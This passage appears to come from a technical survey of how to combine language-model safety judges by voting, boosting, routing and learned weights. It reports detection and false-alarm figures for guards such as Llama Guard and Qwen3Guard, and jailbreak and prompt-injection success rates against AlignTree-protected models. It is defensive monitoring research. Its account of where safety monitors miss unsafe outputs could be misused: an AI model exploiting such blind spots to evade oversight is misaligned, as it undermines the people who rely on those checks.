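| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 76.1 | 26.6 | 89.0 | 70.5 | 81.5 | 19.2 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 63.7 | 40.8 | 88.6 | 69.7 | 83.9 | 24.5 |

Before further training, ShieldGemma was the worst of the three guards at detecting unsafe outputs but the best at naming their hazard category. Category scores were low partly because each guard had learned a different list of categories from the benchmark's. Training on the benchmark's list improved both detection and categorization.

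On data from two sources absent from training, category F1 fell below 30%. Accuracy stayed above 80%, but this overstates performance. Qwen3Guard's accuracy was high because most of the samples were safe, and its F1 for detecting unsafe samples was only 36.9%.

Cruz Filho and colleagues found that guards sometimes get the category wrong because they fail to detect any hazard. They tested guards on prompts that each had a single correct category. Llama Guard 3 caught 73.6% of the unsafe prompts and flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones. On the part of the test with the most even mix of categories, its F1 averaged 55.6% across categories, ranging from 77.5% for physical harm to 38.4% for nonviolent crime. When it missed the right category, it usually labelled the prompt "safe" rather than assigning it to a similar hazard category.

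They also trained a much smaller classifier, with 66 million parameters, on Llama Guard's labels. It caught more of the unsafe prompts (77.1%) but had a lower category F1 (50.0%) and flagged 10.3% of the harmless prompts. Harmful advice and nonviolent crime were difficult for both models, which the researchers attribute to how they defined the categories.

### Two judges with opposite faults

A made-up example with ten hazards, so that K is 11, shows how differently a judge can perform at detecting unsafe outputs and at naming their hazards. The example uses two new judges, also called A and B, and each unsafe output belongs to one hazard.

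| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| On unsafe outputs, names the right hazard | 10% | 40% |
| On unsafe outputs, names a wrong hazard | 90% | 0% |
| On unsafe outputs, says "safe" | 0% | 60% |
| On safe outputs, says "safe" | 100% | 60% |
| On safe outputs, names a random hazard | 0% | 40% |

Judge A detects unsafe outputs perfectly but picks the hazard category at random. If all the weight is on unsafe outputs, its accuracy with 11 labels is 10%, barely above the chance level of 9.1%. The ladder of thresholds for 11 labels offers no improvement on 10%, so a developer who looked only at category accuracy might discard a perfect detector.

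Judge B names the right hazard four times as often as A, and its accuracy with 11 labels is at least 40% on any mix of safe and unsafe outputs. But it flags 40% of safe outputs and 40% of unsafe ones, so its flag doesn't help tell them apart. If safe and unsafe outputs have equal weight, its edge as a detector is zero.

A plurality vote doesn't help. In a large panel of independent judges like B, about 60% label any given output "safe", so the panel never flags anything.

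However, the hazard names do contain useful information. All B-type judges that flag an unsafe output name the same hazard, whereas their flags on a safe output are spread over ten hazards, with about 4% of the panel choosing each. Two judges name the same hazard on 16% of unsafe outputs and 1.6% of safe ones.

A developer can flag an output when enough judges agree on one hazard. With 50 independent judges and a threshold of ten votes for the same hazard, the panel misses fewer than 1 unsafe output in 1,000 and flags about 1 safe output in 4,000. Merging all the hazards into a single "unsafe" label before the vote would discard the information about which hazard each judge chose.

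Llama Guard 3's errors on unsafe prompts resemble B's, since it mostly outputs either the right category or "safe". But it flags unsafe prompts about 15 times as often as harmless ones, so its flag is informative even without the category.

### Scattered and concentrated errors

The right label can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are spread across the other labels. Suppose each of 100 independent judges gives the right label 30% of the time and each of the ten other labels 7% of the time. A wrong label then ties or beats the right one on fewer than 0.3% of outputs.

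Suppose each judge is still right 30% of the time but gives one particular wrong label 40% of the time, with the remaining 30% spread over the other nine labels. A panel of 100 such judges is right only about one time in ten, and a panel of 1,000 almost never is. These judges have the same accuracy as the earlier ones, and therefore the same edge over 1/11.

Concentrated errors are likely when two categories are similar or when judges have learned from similar data. The models in the earlier multiple-choice tests often chose the same wrong answer.

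The damage depends on which wrong label wins the vote. If the judges confuse hate with another hazard, such as violent crime, the panel names the wrong hazard but still flags the output. If 40% of them vote "safe" and no single hazard gets as many votes, the panel passes the output, even though 60% of its members flagged it. Merging the hazards into one "unsafe" label before the vote would correct this second mistake.

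Merging the labels into two can also cause mistakes. The judges with scattered errors label a safe output "safe" only 30% of the time, so 70% of them flag it. A plurality vote over 11 labels still labels the output "safe", but a majority vote over two labels flags every safe output. The developer would have to raise the threshold for flagging to, say, 80%, which would still catch unsafe outputs because 93% of these judges flag them.

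The table shows what four voting rules do with a large panel of independent judges.

| Flag the output when | Judge A | Judge B | Judge with scattered errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hazard gets more votes than any other label | Correct | Never flags | Correct |
| Most judges name some hazard | Correct | Never flags | Flags everything |
| One hazard gets more than 20% of the votes | Never flags | Correct | Correct |
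| "Safe" gets at most 1/11 of the votes | Correct | Never flags | Correct |

No rule in the table works for all three. A developer with labelled outputs can choose a rule by counting how often the judges give each label to each kind of output. Real judges also tend to make the same mistakes as each other, which would make every panel less reliable than these.

### One threshold for detection

If the developer cares only about detection, the theory no longer depends on the number of categories. This follows from Bressan and colleagues' theorem on mistakes with unequal penalties, with a penalty of 1 for confusing "safe" with a hazard, in either direction, and 0 for confusing two hazards.

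For each set of labels that might contain the right one, the theorem uses the lowest expected cost that a random guesser can guarantee. Let s be the probability that the guesser answers "safe". The expected cost is then 1 − s on a safe output and s on an unsafe one, which leaves only three cases:

- If the set contains only "safe", the guesser sets s to 1 and pays 0.
- If the set contains only hazards, the guesser sets s to 0 and pays 0.
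- If the set contains "safe" and at least one hazard, the worst expected cost is the larger of s and 1 − s. Its lowest value is 1/2, at s = 1/2.

The ladder therefore has only one threshold above zero, and it is 1/2 for every K. As in ordinary two-label boosting, a safe/unsafe error below 1/2 on every reweighting is enough. If misses and false alarms have different costs, the same calculation gives the two-label threshold discussed earlier.

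Judge A meets this condition easily because its cost is always zero, but Judge B fails it because its cost is 0.6 when all the weight is on unsafe outputs. The agreement rule can still make B usable because the rule uses the hazard names, which do not affect the cost.

Adding hazard categories doesn't raise the threshold, but it can still make the condition harder to meet, because there are more categories that every judge might miss. For example, if every judge in a pool labels self-harm outputs "safe", the pool has no edge on an even mix of self-harm and safe outputs, however well it detects the other nine hazards.

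### Four designs for a detector

A developer with ten hazards to cover can combine judges in several ways.

| Design | Labels needed for training | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Merge all hazards into "unsafe" | "Safe" or "unsafe" for each output | One rate, set by one threshold |
| One yes/no detector per hazard | Ten yes/no labels for each output | Up to the sum of ten rates |
| Detect, then name | "Safe" or "unsafe" for each output, plus the hazards of unsafe ones | No more than the first stage produces |
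| Flag when the vote rules out "safe" | "Safe" or a hazard for each output | None on the training outputs if the judges keep their edge |

Merging the categories is the simplest design and needs the least labelling. Ordinary AdaBoost applies, even if the categories overlap. But the developer doesn't learn what kind of harm was detected, and can't use the judges' agreement about the hazard as evidence.

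Separate detectors handle overlaps well, since an output that fits two hazard categories has two chances of being caught. They can also use different methods. According to NVIDIA's page, judging defamation, intellectual property and elections may require up-to-date facts, so a developer could give those detectors access to a search engine.

Specialized training can help too. Mo and colleagues trained small guards, each on one group of hazards, and compared them with a guard of the same size trained on all the groups. On agent safety, the specialist's F1 was 94.4%, compared with 80.6% for the general guard. The advantage was smaller in three other groups, and the specialist did slightly worse on non-violent unethical behaviour (81.5% versus 82.6%).

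The main disadvantage is that false alarms accumulate. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) gives the rate for a system that raises an alarm when any of its classifiers does. If classifier i has a false positive rate φᵢ and false alarms are independent, the combined rate is

1 − (1 − φ₁)(1 − φ₂)…(1 − φₙ).

If ten detectors each flag 1% of safe outputs independently, together they flag 9.6%. Without independence, the combined rate can be anywhere from 1%, if all ten flag the same outputs, to 10%, if no two flag the same output. To guarantee a combined rate of at most 1%, the developer has to hold each detector to 0.1%, which requires stricter thresholds that miss more unsafe outputs.

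A developer can measure the combined false alarm rate by running all ten detectors on the same safe outputs and finding the fraction that at least one detector flags. This accounts for any overlap between the detectors' false alarms.

Measuring misses takes more data, because each hazard needs its own test. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 unsafe outputs, so ten hazards need about 3,000. Existing datasets have too few examples of some hazards. Mo and colleagues have only 70 samples that belong only to the child abuse category, and even catching all of them would show only that the miss rate is below about 4%.

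Rare hazards are also hard to learn. Cruz Filho and colleagues trained their classifiers with more weight on the positive examples of each hazard, especially for rare hazards. Without this weighting, one small network's self-harm F1 fell from 57.3% to 19.6%, and the share of all unsafe prompts it caught fell from 48.7% to 26.0%.

The two-stage design avoids most of this accumulation because only flagged outputs reach the naming stage. An output given the wrong category is still flagged as unsafe. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard is close to this design. *SalamahBench* (2026) reports that one part of the model decides whether the text is safe and another predicts the category.

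Mo and colleagues' RouteGuard gives its second stage more power. A first model, the router, either passes an exchange as safe or sends it to one or more of five specialist guards. If none of them finds a violation, the system also passes the exchange. A false alarm therefore requires mistakes at both stages, but a mistake at either stage can cause a miss. If the router and the right specialist each caught 95% of unsafe outputs independently, the system would catch about 90%.

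On familiar data, RouteGuard detected unsafe samples with 89.2% accuracy, about as well as the best single guards. On the new sources, it did modestly better than the best single guard tested there, with an accuracy of 87.1% against 84.8% and a category F1 of 30.4% against 28.9%. RouteGuard is also easier to extend, because a developer can add a specialist for a new hazard and update only the router.

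The last design uses the earlier elimination result for K labels. With 11 labels, the developer can rule out "safe" whenever that label gets 1/11 of the votes or less. If the judges keep their edge, this rule never flags a safe training output.

But the rule may miss many unsafe outputs. Suppose boosting gives the right label more than a fraction *a* of the votes on every training output, so we can rule out any label with a fraction of *a* or less. On an unsafe output, "safe" can still have nearly 1 − *a* of the votes. The rule is certain to eliminate "safe" only if 1 − *a* is no larger than *a*, so *a* must be at least 1/2. Guaranteeing that the rule catches every unsafe output therefore again requires an accuracy of at least 1/2, although judges with scattered errors can do so with much lower accuracy.

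### When categories are worth having

If the developer only needs to block unsafe outputs, merging the categories is the best starting point because it needs the fewest labels and has only one false positive rate to control. Separate categories are worth using when specialist judges detect some hazards much better than a general judge does, or when the judges agree on the hazard far more often for unsafe outputs than for safe ones. The developer can check both conditions on labelled data before paying for more category labels.

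Categories are also useful when policies differ. A service for adults may permit sexual content that a service for children must block, and a single "unsafe" label can't serve both. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" level addresses a related problem, which is that what counts as unsafe differs between benchmarks. On one set of prompts, the 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 91.4% when controversial cases counted as unsafe and 76.0% when they counted as safe. On another set, the figures were 68.8% and 81.3%, respectively.

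A developer can keep detailed categories in the data without asking the judge to name them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard whose developers used fine subcategories to generate varied training examples. The subcategories also let them measure where the guard fails and match its coverage to another company's policy. The training labels were only "safe" and "unsafe", which helped limit labelling errors.

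## Experiments that boosted or combined language-model judges

No published work appears to test AdaBoost on a pool of safety judges. Researchers have boosted question-answering language models, and they have combined safety judges in other ways. The boosting experiments come from work on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from weaker models' labels. Burns and colleagues proposed this setup in 2023 as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

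### Boosting models that answer questions

In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on labelled multiple-choice questions, in rounds modelled on AdaBoost. The small models then jointly labelled new questions, and a larger model learned from those labels. The experiments tested question answering, not safety detection.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so the method weights each token of each correct answer instead of each question. A round has four steps:

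1. Draw tokens at random according to their weights, and train a new expert to predict only those tokens.
2. Add up the weights of all the tokens that the expert gets wrong. The total is its weighted error ε. Stop if ε is not below ε_pre, the error of the model before any of this training.
3. Give the expert the vote α = ln((1−ε)/ε) + ln(ε_pre/(1−ε_pre)).
4. Multiply the weight of each token that the expert got wrong by e^α, and rescale the weights to sum to one.

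To label a new question, the method averages the experts' next-token probabilities, weighted by their votes, and draws a token from the result. It repeats this until the answer is complete, then picks the listed option closest to that answer.

The second term of the vote replaces SAMME's ln(K−1), where K would be the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, ln(K−1) is about 10.8. Experts with errors of 30% and 40% would then get votes of 11.7 and 11.2, so they would count almost equally. If ε_pre is 50%, the new term is zero and the votes are 0.85 and 0.41. The new term is also stricter, because an expert has to beat the pretrained model instead of a random guess among 50,000 tokens.

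For experiments with Pythia models, the paper's tables list votes between about 8.7 and 11.7. This is roughly what the old term would give, so it is unclear whether those experiments used the new term.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5 models, with at most five rounds of boosting. The table gives accuracy in percent for experts with 3 billion parameters and students with 7 billion. The questions in ARC cover school science, those in Quartz cover how one quantity affects another, and those in Math-mc cover mathematics. In the last two rows, the experts learned from easier questions and the test used harder ones.

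| Test | One 3B expert | Boosted 3B experts | 7B model trained on the experts' labelled questions | 7B student of one expert | 7B student of boosted experts | 7B student given true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 54.0 | 57.0 | 56.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 59.4 |
| Quartz | 81.3 | 85.2 | 83.5 | 85.0 | 88.1 | 88.8 |
| Math-mc | 61.7 | 64.0 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 65.0 | 65.9 |
| ARC, harder questions | 43.0 | 45.8 | 45.4 | 45.4 | 46.7 | 51.2 |
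| Quartz, harder questions | 81.0 | 82.0 | 82.5 | 83.3 | 85.7 | 87.5 |

Boosting improved the experts by 2.3 to 4.0 percentage points on the first three tests, and their students by 2.0 to 3.2. On those tests the students came within a point of a model trained on the true labels. (The table omits harder Math-mc questions because the paper gives a single expert's accuracy on them as 33.0% in one place and 50.2% in another.)

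Every expert has to process every question, so three 3B experts need more computation than one 7B model. The fairest comparison is therefore with the 7B model that learned from the same labelled questions. The boosted experts beat it by 1.0, 1.7 and 1.1 points on the familiar questions in the first three tests. They had no consistent advantage on harder questions, where they were 0.3 points ahead on ARC and 0.5 behind on Quartz. On college mathematics questions from another benchmark, the 7B model scored 44% and the boosted experts 37%.

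Agrawal and colleagues also tried giving five experts equal votes. With 3B experts, accuracy was 52.8% on ARC, 76.0% on Quartz and 56.3% on Math-mc, worse than a single expert on all three. One likely reason is that later experts concentrate on tokens that earlier ones got wrong and may be poor at everything else. But the equal-vote baseline always used five experts, whereas EnsemW2S used a number of rounds chosen on validation data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the vote weights.

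The Pythia results are harder to explain. Across 15 pairings of expert and student on the harder Quartz questions, the boosted experts were less accurate than a single expert in 14, and their labels for the student's training questions were less accurate in 12. Yet the student improved in 13, so more accurate experts can't explain most of those gains. Many of these small experts scored close to 50%, which is chance on Quartz's two-option questions, so some of the differences may be noise.

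An appendix describes an experiment closer to the case of a binary judge, in which a model has to say whether a proposed answer to a science question from the SciQ dataset is right. Ordinary AdaBoost applies because there are only two labels. Using mostly GPT-2 models, boosting raised accuracy by 6.5% on average when training and test questions came from the same mix, and by 3% on harder questions. In one pairing, the student did better than the same model trained on true labels. On harder questions, however, the students in the smallest and largest pairings did not improve even when their teachers did. The baseline was a single weak model, so the boosted version also used several times as much computation.

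Earlier in 2024, Sang and colleagues had already tried using ensembles as weak supervisors on language tasks with two labels. Agrawal and colleagues describe the gains as limited.

### An error in the convergence theorem

Agrawal and colleagues state a theorem that the training error falls exponentially as long as every expert's weighted error is below ε_pre. The earlier counterexample to SAMME, which has three outputs (a, b and c) and two judges that never distinguish a from b, also disproves this theorem.

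If each label is a one-token answer and the pretrained model gives all three outputs the label 1, the model is right only on output a, so ε_pre is 2/3. The new term is ln((2/3)/(1/3)) = ln 2, which equals SAMME's ln(K−1) with three labels. The votes and weights are therefore the same as before. No weighted error exceeds 1/3, so the theorem's condition holds in every round.

The paper's final bound can be written as

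error ≤ exp(−(ε_pre/(1−ε_pre)) · Σ(ε_pre − εₜ)).

This gives 19% after two rounds and 4% after four, but the vote's true error never falls below 1/3. Drawing the label at random in proportion to the votes doesn't help, because the expected error is then exactly 1/3.

The mistake is in the normalising factor Z, the total weight after the update and before rescaling. The proof needs Z to be below 1. From step 4,

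Z = (1−ε) + εe^α = (1−ε)/(1−ε_pre),

which is above 1 whenever ε is below ε_pre. This makes sense, because a positive vote increases the weight of the mistakes and leaves the other weights alone. In the counterexample, Z is 2 in the first round and 2.5 in the second, so a product of Zs grows with every round.

A correct version exists when ε_pre is at most 1/2. Let A be the sum of all the votes. If the label with the most votes is wrong, the right label has at most half of A, so experts with at least half of A made a mistake on that token. Updates without rescaling would have multiplied the token's weight by at least e^(A/2). The average of these multipliers over all the tokens is the product of the Zs, so

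training error ≤ e^(−A/2) · Z₁Z₂…Z_T = ∏ √(εₜ(1−εₜ) / (ε_pre(1−ε_pre))).

If ε_pre is at most 1/2 and every εₜ is below ε_pre by at least a fixed amount, the bound shrinks exponentially. When ε_pre = 1/2, the bound is the usual one for AdaBoost. When ε_pre is above 1/2, a factor in the bound is below 1 only if εₜ is below 1 − ε_pre. In the counterexample, 1 − ε_pre is 1/3, and the weighted errors settle at that value.

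Some of the experiments probably fall outside the corrected theorem. On Quartz, even after training, the experts from the two smallest Pythia models got about two-thirds or more of the test tokens wrong, so their pretrained error was probably above 1/2. The measured gains don't depend on the theorem, but the theorem can't explain the gains in those cases.

### Learned weights for safety detectors

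Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *AID*, combined existing safety detectors using weights learned from labelled text. Unlike AdaBoost, which gives each judge the same vote on every output, AID adjusts the weights to the text:

s(x) = w₁(x)s₁(x) + … + w_N(x)s_N(x).

Here sᵢ(x) is the score from detector i, and the N weights are positive and sum to one. AID converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small model computes the weights from the embedding. Wang and colleagues trained this model on 2,000 sentences per task to separate the average scores of safe and unsafe text.

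The paper gives an example in which equal weights fail. Safe texts lie near zero on a line, two kinds of unsafe text lie on opposite sides, and each detector recognises one kind. As a text moves along the line, one detector's score rises while the other's falls, so averaging the two can rank one kind of unsafe text below safe text. Weights that depend on the text fix this by giving more weight to the relevant detector. A fixed rule also works if each detector first converts its score into a verdict of safe or unsafe, and the system flags a text when either verdict is unsafe.

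The tests used Wikipedia comments and tweets written by people, not model outputs. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random unsafe text above a random safe one. On a mix of toxic and offensive text, AID reached an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.77 for the best of eight detectors and 0.71 for a plain average of all eight. Wang and colleagues report a median gain of 0.12 over the best individual detector.

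However, they built these eight detectors themselves and trained them only on unsafe text. The advantage was much smaller when they combined three publicly released detectors:

| Method | AUC for hate speech | AUC for offensive text |
|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Plain average of three | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| AID | 0.93 | 0.96 |

A plain average provides at least half of the gain and needs no labels. Both combinations run three detectors instead of one, and the paper does not compare them with a single detector that uses the same total compute.

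AID's larger gains may come more from the embedding than from the detectors. On the mixed task, two detectors scored 0.70 and 0.77 alone and 0.73 as a plain average, but 0.90 with AID's weights. The small model learns from both the embedding and the labels, so the weights can carry information beyond the detectors' scores. With only one detector, the weight is always 1, so the embedding has no effect and AID scores 0.70, the same as that detector alone. A classifier trained directly on the embeddings would show how much the detectors add, but the main comparisons don't include one.

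Fixed weights need fewer labels to fit. *JudgeProfile* (2026) describes a method in which a single judge scores several attributes of an answer and each attribute is given a fitted weight. With 256 labels from each data source, this was more accurate than fine-tuning for all four judges tested. For three of them, 32 labels were enough to beat fine-tuning with 256. In a separate test of nine judges, the gains levelled off after 128 to 256 labels. A developer could try the same approach on a safety judge before paying for a larger panel.

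### Panels of different models

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *HeteroGuard*, tested whether three different judges do better than three copies of one judge. They formed all 20 possible three-judge panels from six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and gave every judge the same prompt. A panel flagged a response when at least two of its judges classified it as harmful. They tested the panels on responses from five models to 5,000 prompts.

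The two baselines were Llama Guard 3 and a panel of three copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The panel of copies uses about as much compute as a mixed panel, so comparing them shows the effect of variety. The copies probably do little better than a single Llama judge, because repeating a check only averages out randomness. In the table, "caught" is the percentage of harmful responses flagged, and FPR is the false positive rate in percent. Figures for mixed panels are medians over the 20 panels.

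| Model that wrote the responses | Mixed panel: caught | FPR | Three copies: caught | FPR | Llama Guard 3: caught | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 43.6 | 3.5 | 49.6 | 5.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| GLM-4-32B | 41.4 | 4.7 | 51.4 | 6.4 | 26.7 | 6.4 |
| phi-4 | 21.6 | 2.9 | 30.6 | 3.2 | 23.2 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.5 | 10.8 | 37.9 | 4.8 | 36.0 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2 | 12.9 | 36.6 | 4.8 | 13.2 | 0.6 |

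On the first three models' responses, the typical mixed panel raised fewer false alarms than the copies but also caught fewer harmful responses. On the two Qwen models' responses, it raised more false alarms and caught more harmful responses. Changing the threshold could produce the same pattern, so the table doesn't show that variety improves detection. The mixed panels had a higher median F1 than the copies on two of the five models and a lower one on the other three.

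On GLM-4-9B, a quarter of the panels had an F1 of at least 49.3%, compared with 46.4% for the copies. But a developer would need labelled outputs to find those panels, and could use the same labels to fit weights for a weighted vote, which Chen and colleagues leave to future work.

A panel of different models can correct a mistake that copies of one model share. In one example, the response was a story in which a girl humiliates a boy, and the reference label was "harmful". All three Llama copies passed it, but a Qwen judge and a Gemma judge outvoted Llama in a mixed panel. The share of responses that were harmful also rose steadily as the number of judges flagging them went from zero to three.

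The reference labels came from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. Another model agreed with it on 99 of 100 sampled responses, but at most nine of those were harmful. The pool also contains a smaller Qwen model, which may share some of the larger one's mistakes and so look more accurate than it is.

Plain majority voting is still used where judges disagree much more. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) uses the majority of three language models for its main results. The three models gave the same label on only about 22% of roughly 280,000 responses. Judges choosing between two labels at random, with equal probability, would all agree 25% of the time, though some of the paper's grading instructions may allow more than two labels. Most results therefore depend on which two judges agree, so weighting the judges could make a large difference.

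Judges can also debate before reaching a verdict. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had one copy of a small model criticise a response, another defend it and a third decide. They measured how well the verdicts agreed with human labels for 11,100 responses to attacks, correcting for chance agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Cost per 10,000 responses |
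|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.76 | $9.03 |
| Debate between copies of Qwen3-14B | 0.73 | $4.13 |
| JailJudge, an earlier multi-agent design, with Qwen3-14B | 0.55 | $4.30 |
| Debate between copies of Qwen3-4B | 0.64 | $2.67 |

The 14B debate came close to GPT-4o at less than half the cost. It also beat the earlier design, which used the same model at a similar cost, so how the judges are combined matters. GPT-4o helped choose which human labels to recheck, so the comparison may slightly favour GPT-4o. Boosting theory doesn't apply to the debate, because each participant's answer depends on what the others wrote.

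### Trees that read activations or judge scores

*AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) used a random forest, in which many decision trees vote. Each tree trains on its own random sample of the examples and does not concentrate on the mistakes of earlier trees, so this is bagging rather than boosting.

AlignTree's forest has 50 small trees and uses two kinds of signal from the monitored model's activations. The first is the position of each layer's activations along a "refusal direction", which the researchers derived from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The second is a set of probabilities from support vector machines, which are classifiers that can separate the two kinds of prompt with curved boundaries. AlignTree blocks harmful prompts before the model answers, so it doesn't grade outputs.

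The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded without and with AlignTree. PAIR and AutoDAN are methods for generating attacks automatically.

| Protected model | Requests for malware | Injected instructions | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 91 → 4 | 50 → 41 | 51 → 6 | 48 → 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 → 5 | 43 → 18 | 14 → 9 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 24 → 10 | 50 → 40 | 36 → 10 | 6 → 1 |

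The forest had trained on other examples of PAIR and AutoDAN, so its success against them is less surprising. The malware requests and injected instructions came from sources not in the training set. AlignTree stopped most of the malware requests that got past Qwen, but had little effect on injected instructions for two of the three models. It caused no extra refusals on four sets of common-sense and science questions, but these are easy cases and provide little evidence of how it handles harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

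Goren and colleagues also tested each signal alone. Using one signal or both takes a similar amount of computation because the monitored model computes the activations anyway. For malware requests to Qwen, attacks succeeded 89% of the time with the refusal direction alone, 33% with the support vector machines alone and 4% with both. But for Llama, the support vector machines alone let through 2% of the malware requests, compared with 5% for both signals. The main results do not include boosted trees or the best single support vector machine, so they don't show whether the forest was the right way to combine the signals.

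*Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) comes closer to boosting on judge scores. Language models scored four linguistic features of users' messages, and the researchers trained seven kinds of classifier to recognise jailbreak attempts from the scores. Two of them, XGBoost and LightGBM, are boosted decision trees. Logistic regression was competitive with them in cross-validation, and some simpler methods did slightly better than the ensembles. The researchers conclude that a weighted sum of the features nearly separates jailbreak attempts from other messages. If so, boosted trees could improve little on logistic regression.

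In that experiment, boosting added new trees but kept the same judges. Giving a misclassified message more weight did not change its four judge scores, so boosting could only improve how the trees used those scores.

### Experiments still to run

The simplest missing experiment would be to run AdaBoost on a fixed pool of safety judges, with human labels for the outputs, and compare the result with an equal vote, log-odds weights, logistic regression and the best single judge. It would also measure each chosen judge's edge on held-out outputs, as in the earlier test of a pool. This would take little computation, because each judge would grade each output only once and the reweighting is simple arithmetic. Lin and colleagues' 11,100 labelled responses would be enough for a first attempt.

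A second experiment would create a new judge in each round. A developer could train a probe on the reweighted activations, or write a new prompt aimed at the outputs that the current vote gets wrong. EnsemW2S trains new experts this way, but for answering questions. None of the safety systems described here does this, so there is no direct evidence on how quickly a new safety judge's edge would shrink.

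Either experiment would need a baseline that uses the same amount of computation. For five judges with 3 billion parameters each, the baseline should be one judge with about 15 billion, or a smaller judge that uses the extra computation for reasoning. Among these comparisons, the 7B model in the EnsemW2S results comes closest to such a baseline for a boosted ensemble, but it would be too small for a fair comparison with five experts.

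The existing tests also leave out conditions that a deployed detector would face. Roughly 1% to 8% of responses in the HeteroGuard data were harmful, far more than the 1 in 10,000 considered earlier. On phi-4, where the rate was about 1%, only one in 12 alarms from the typical mixed panel was correct. None of these studies tests a boosted safety vote against attackers who can query it and adapt. None applies boosting methods known to work with K labels, such as AdaBoost.MR or the shortlist algorithm, to judges that name hazard categories.
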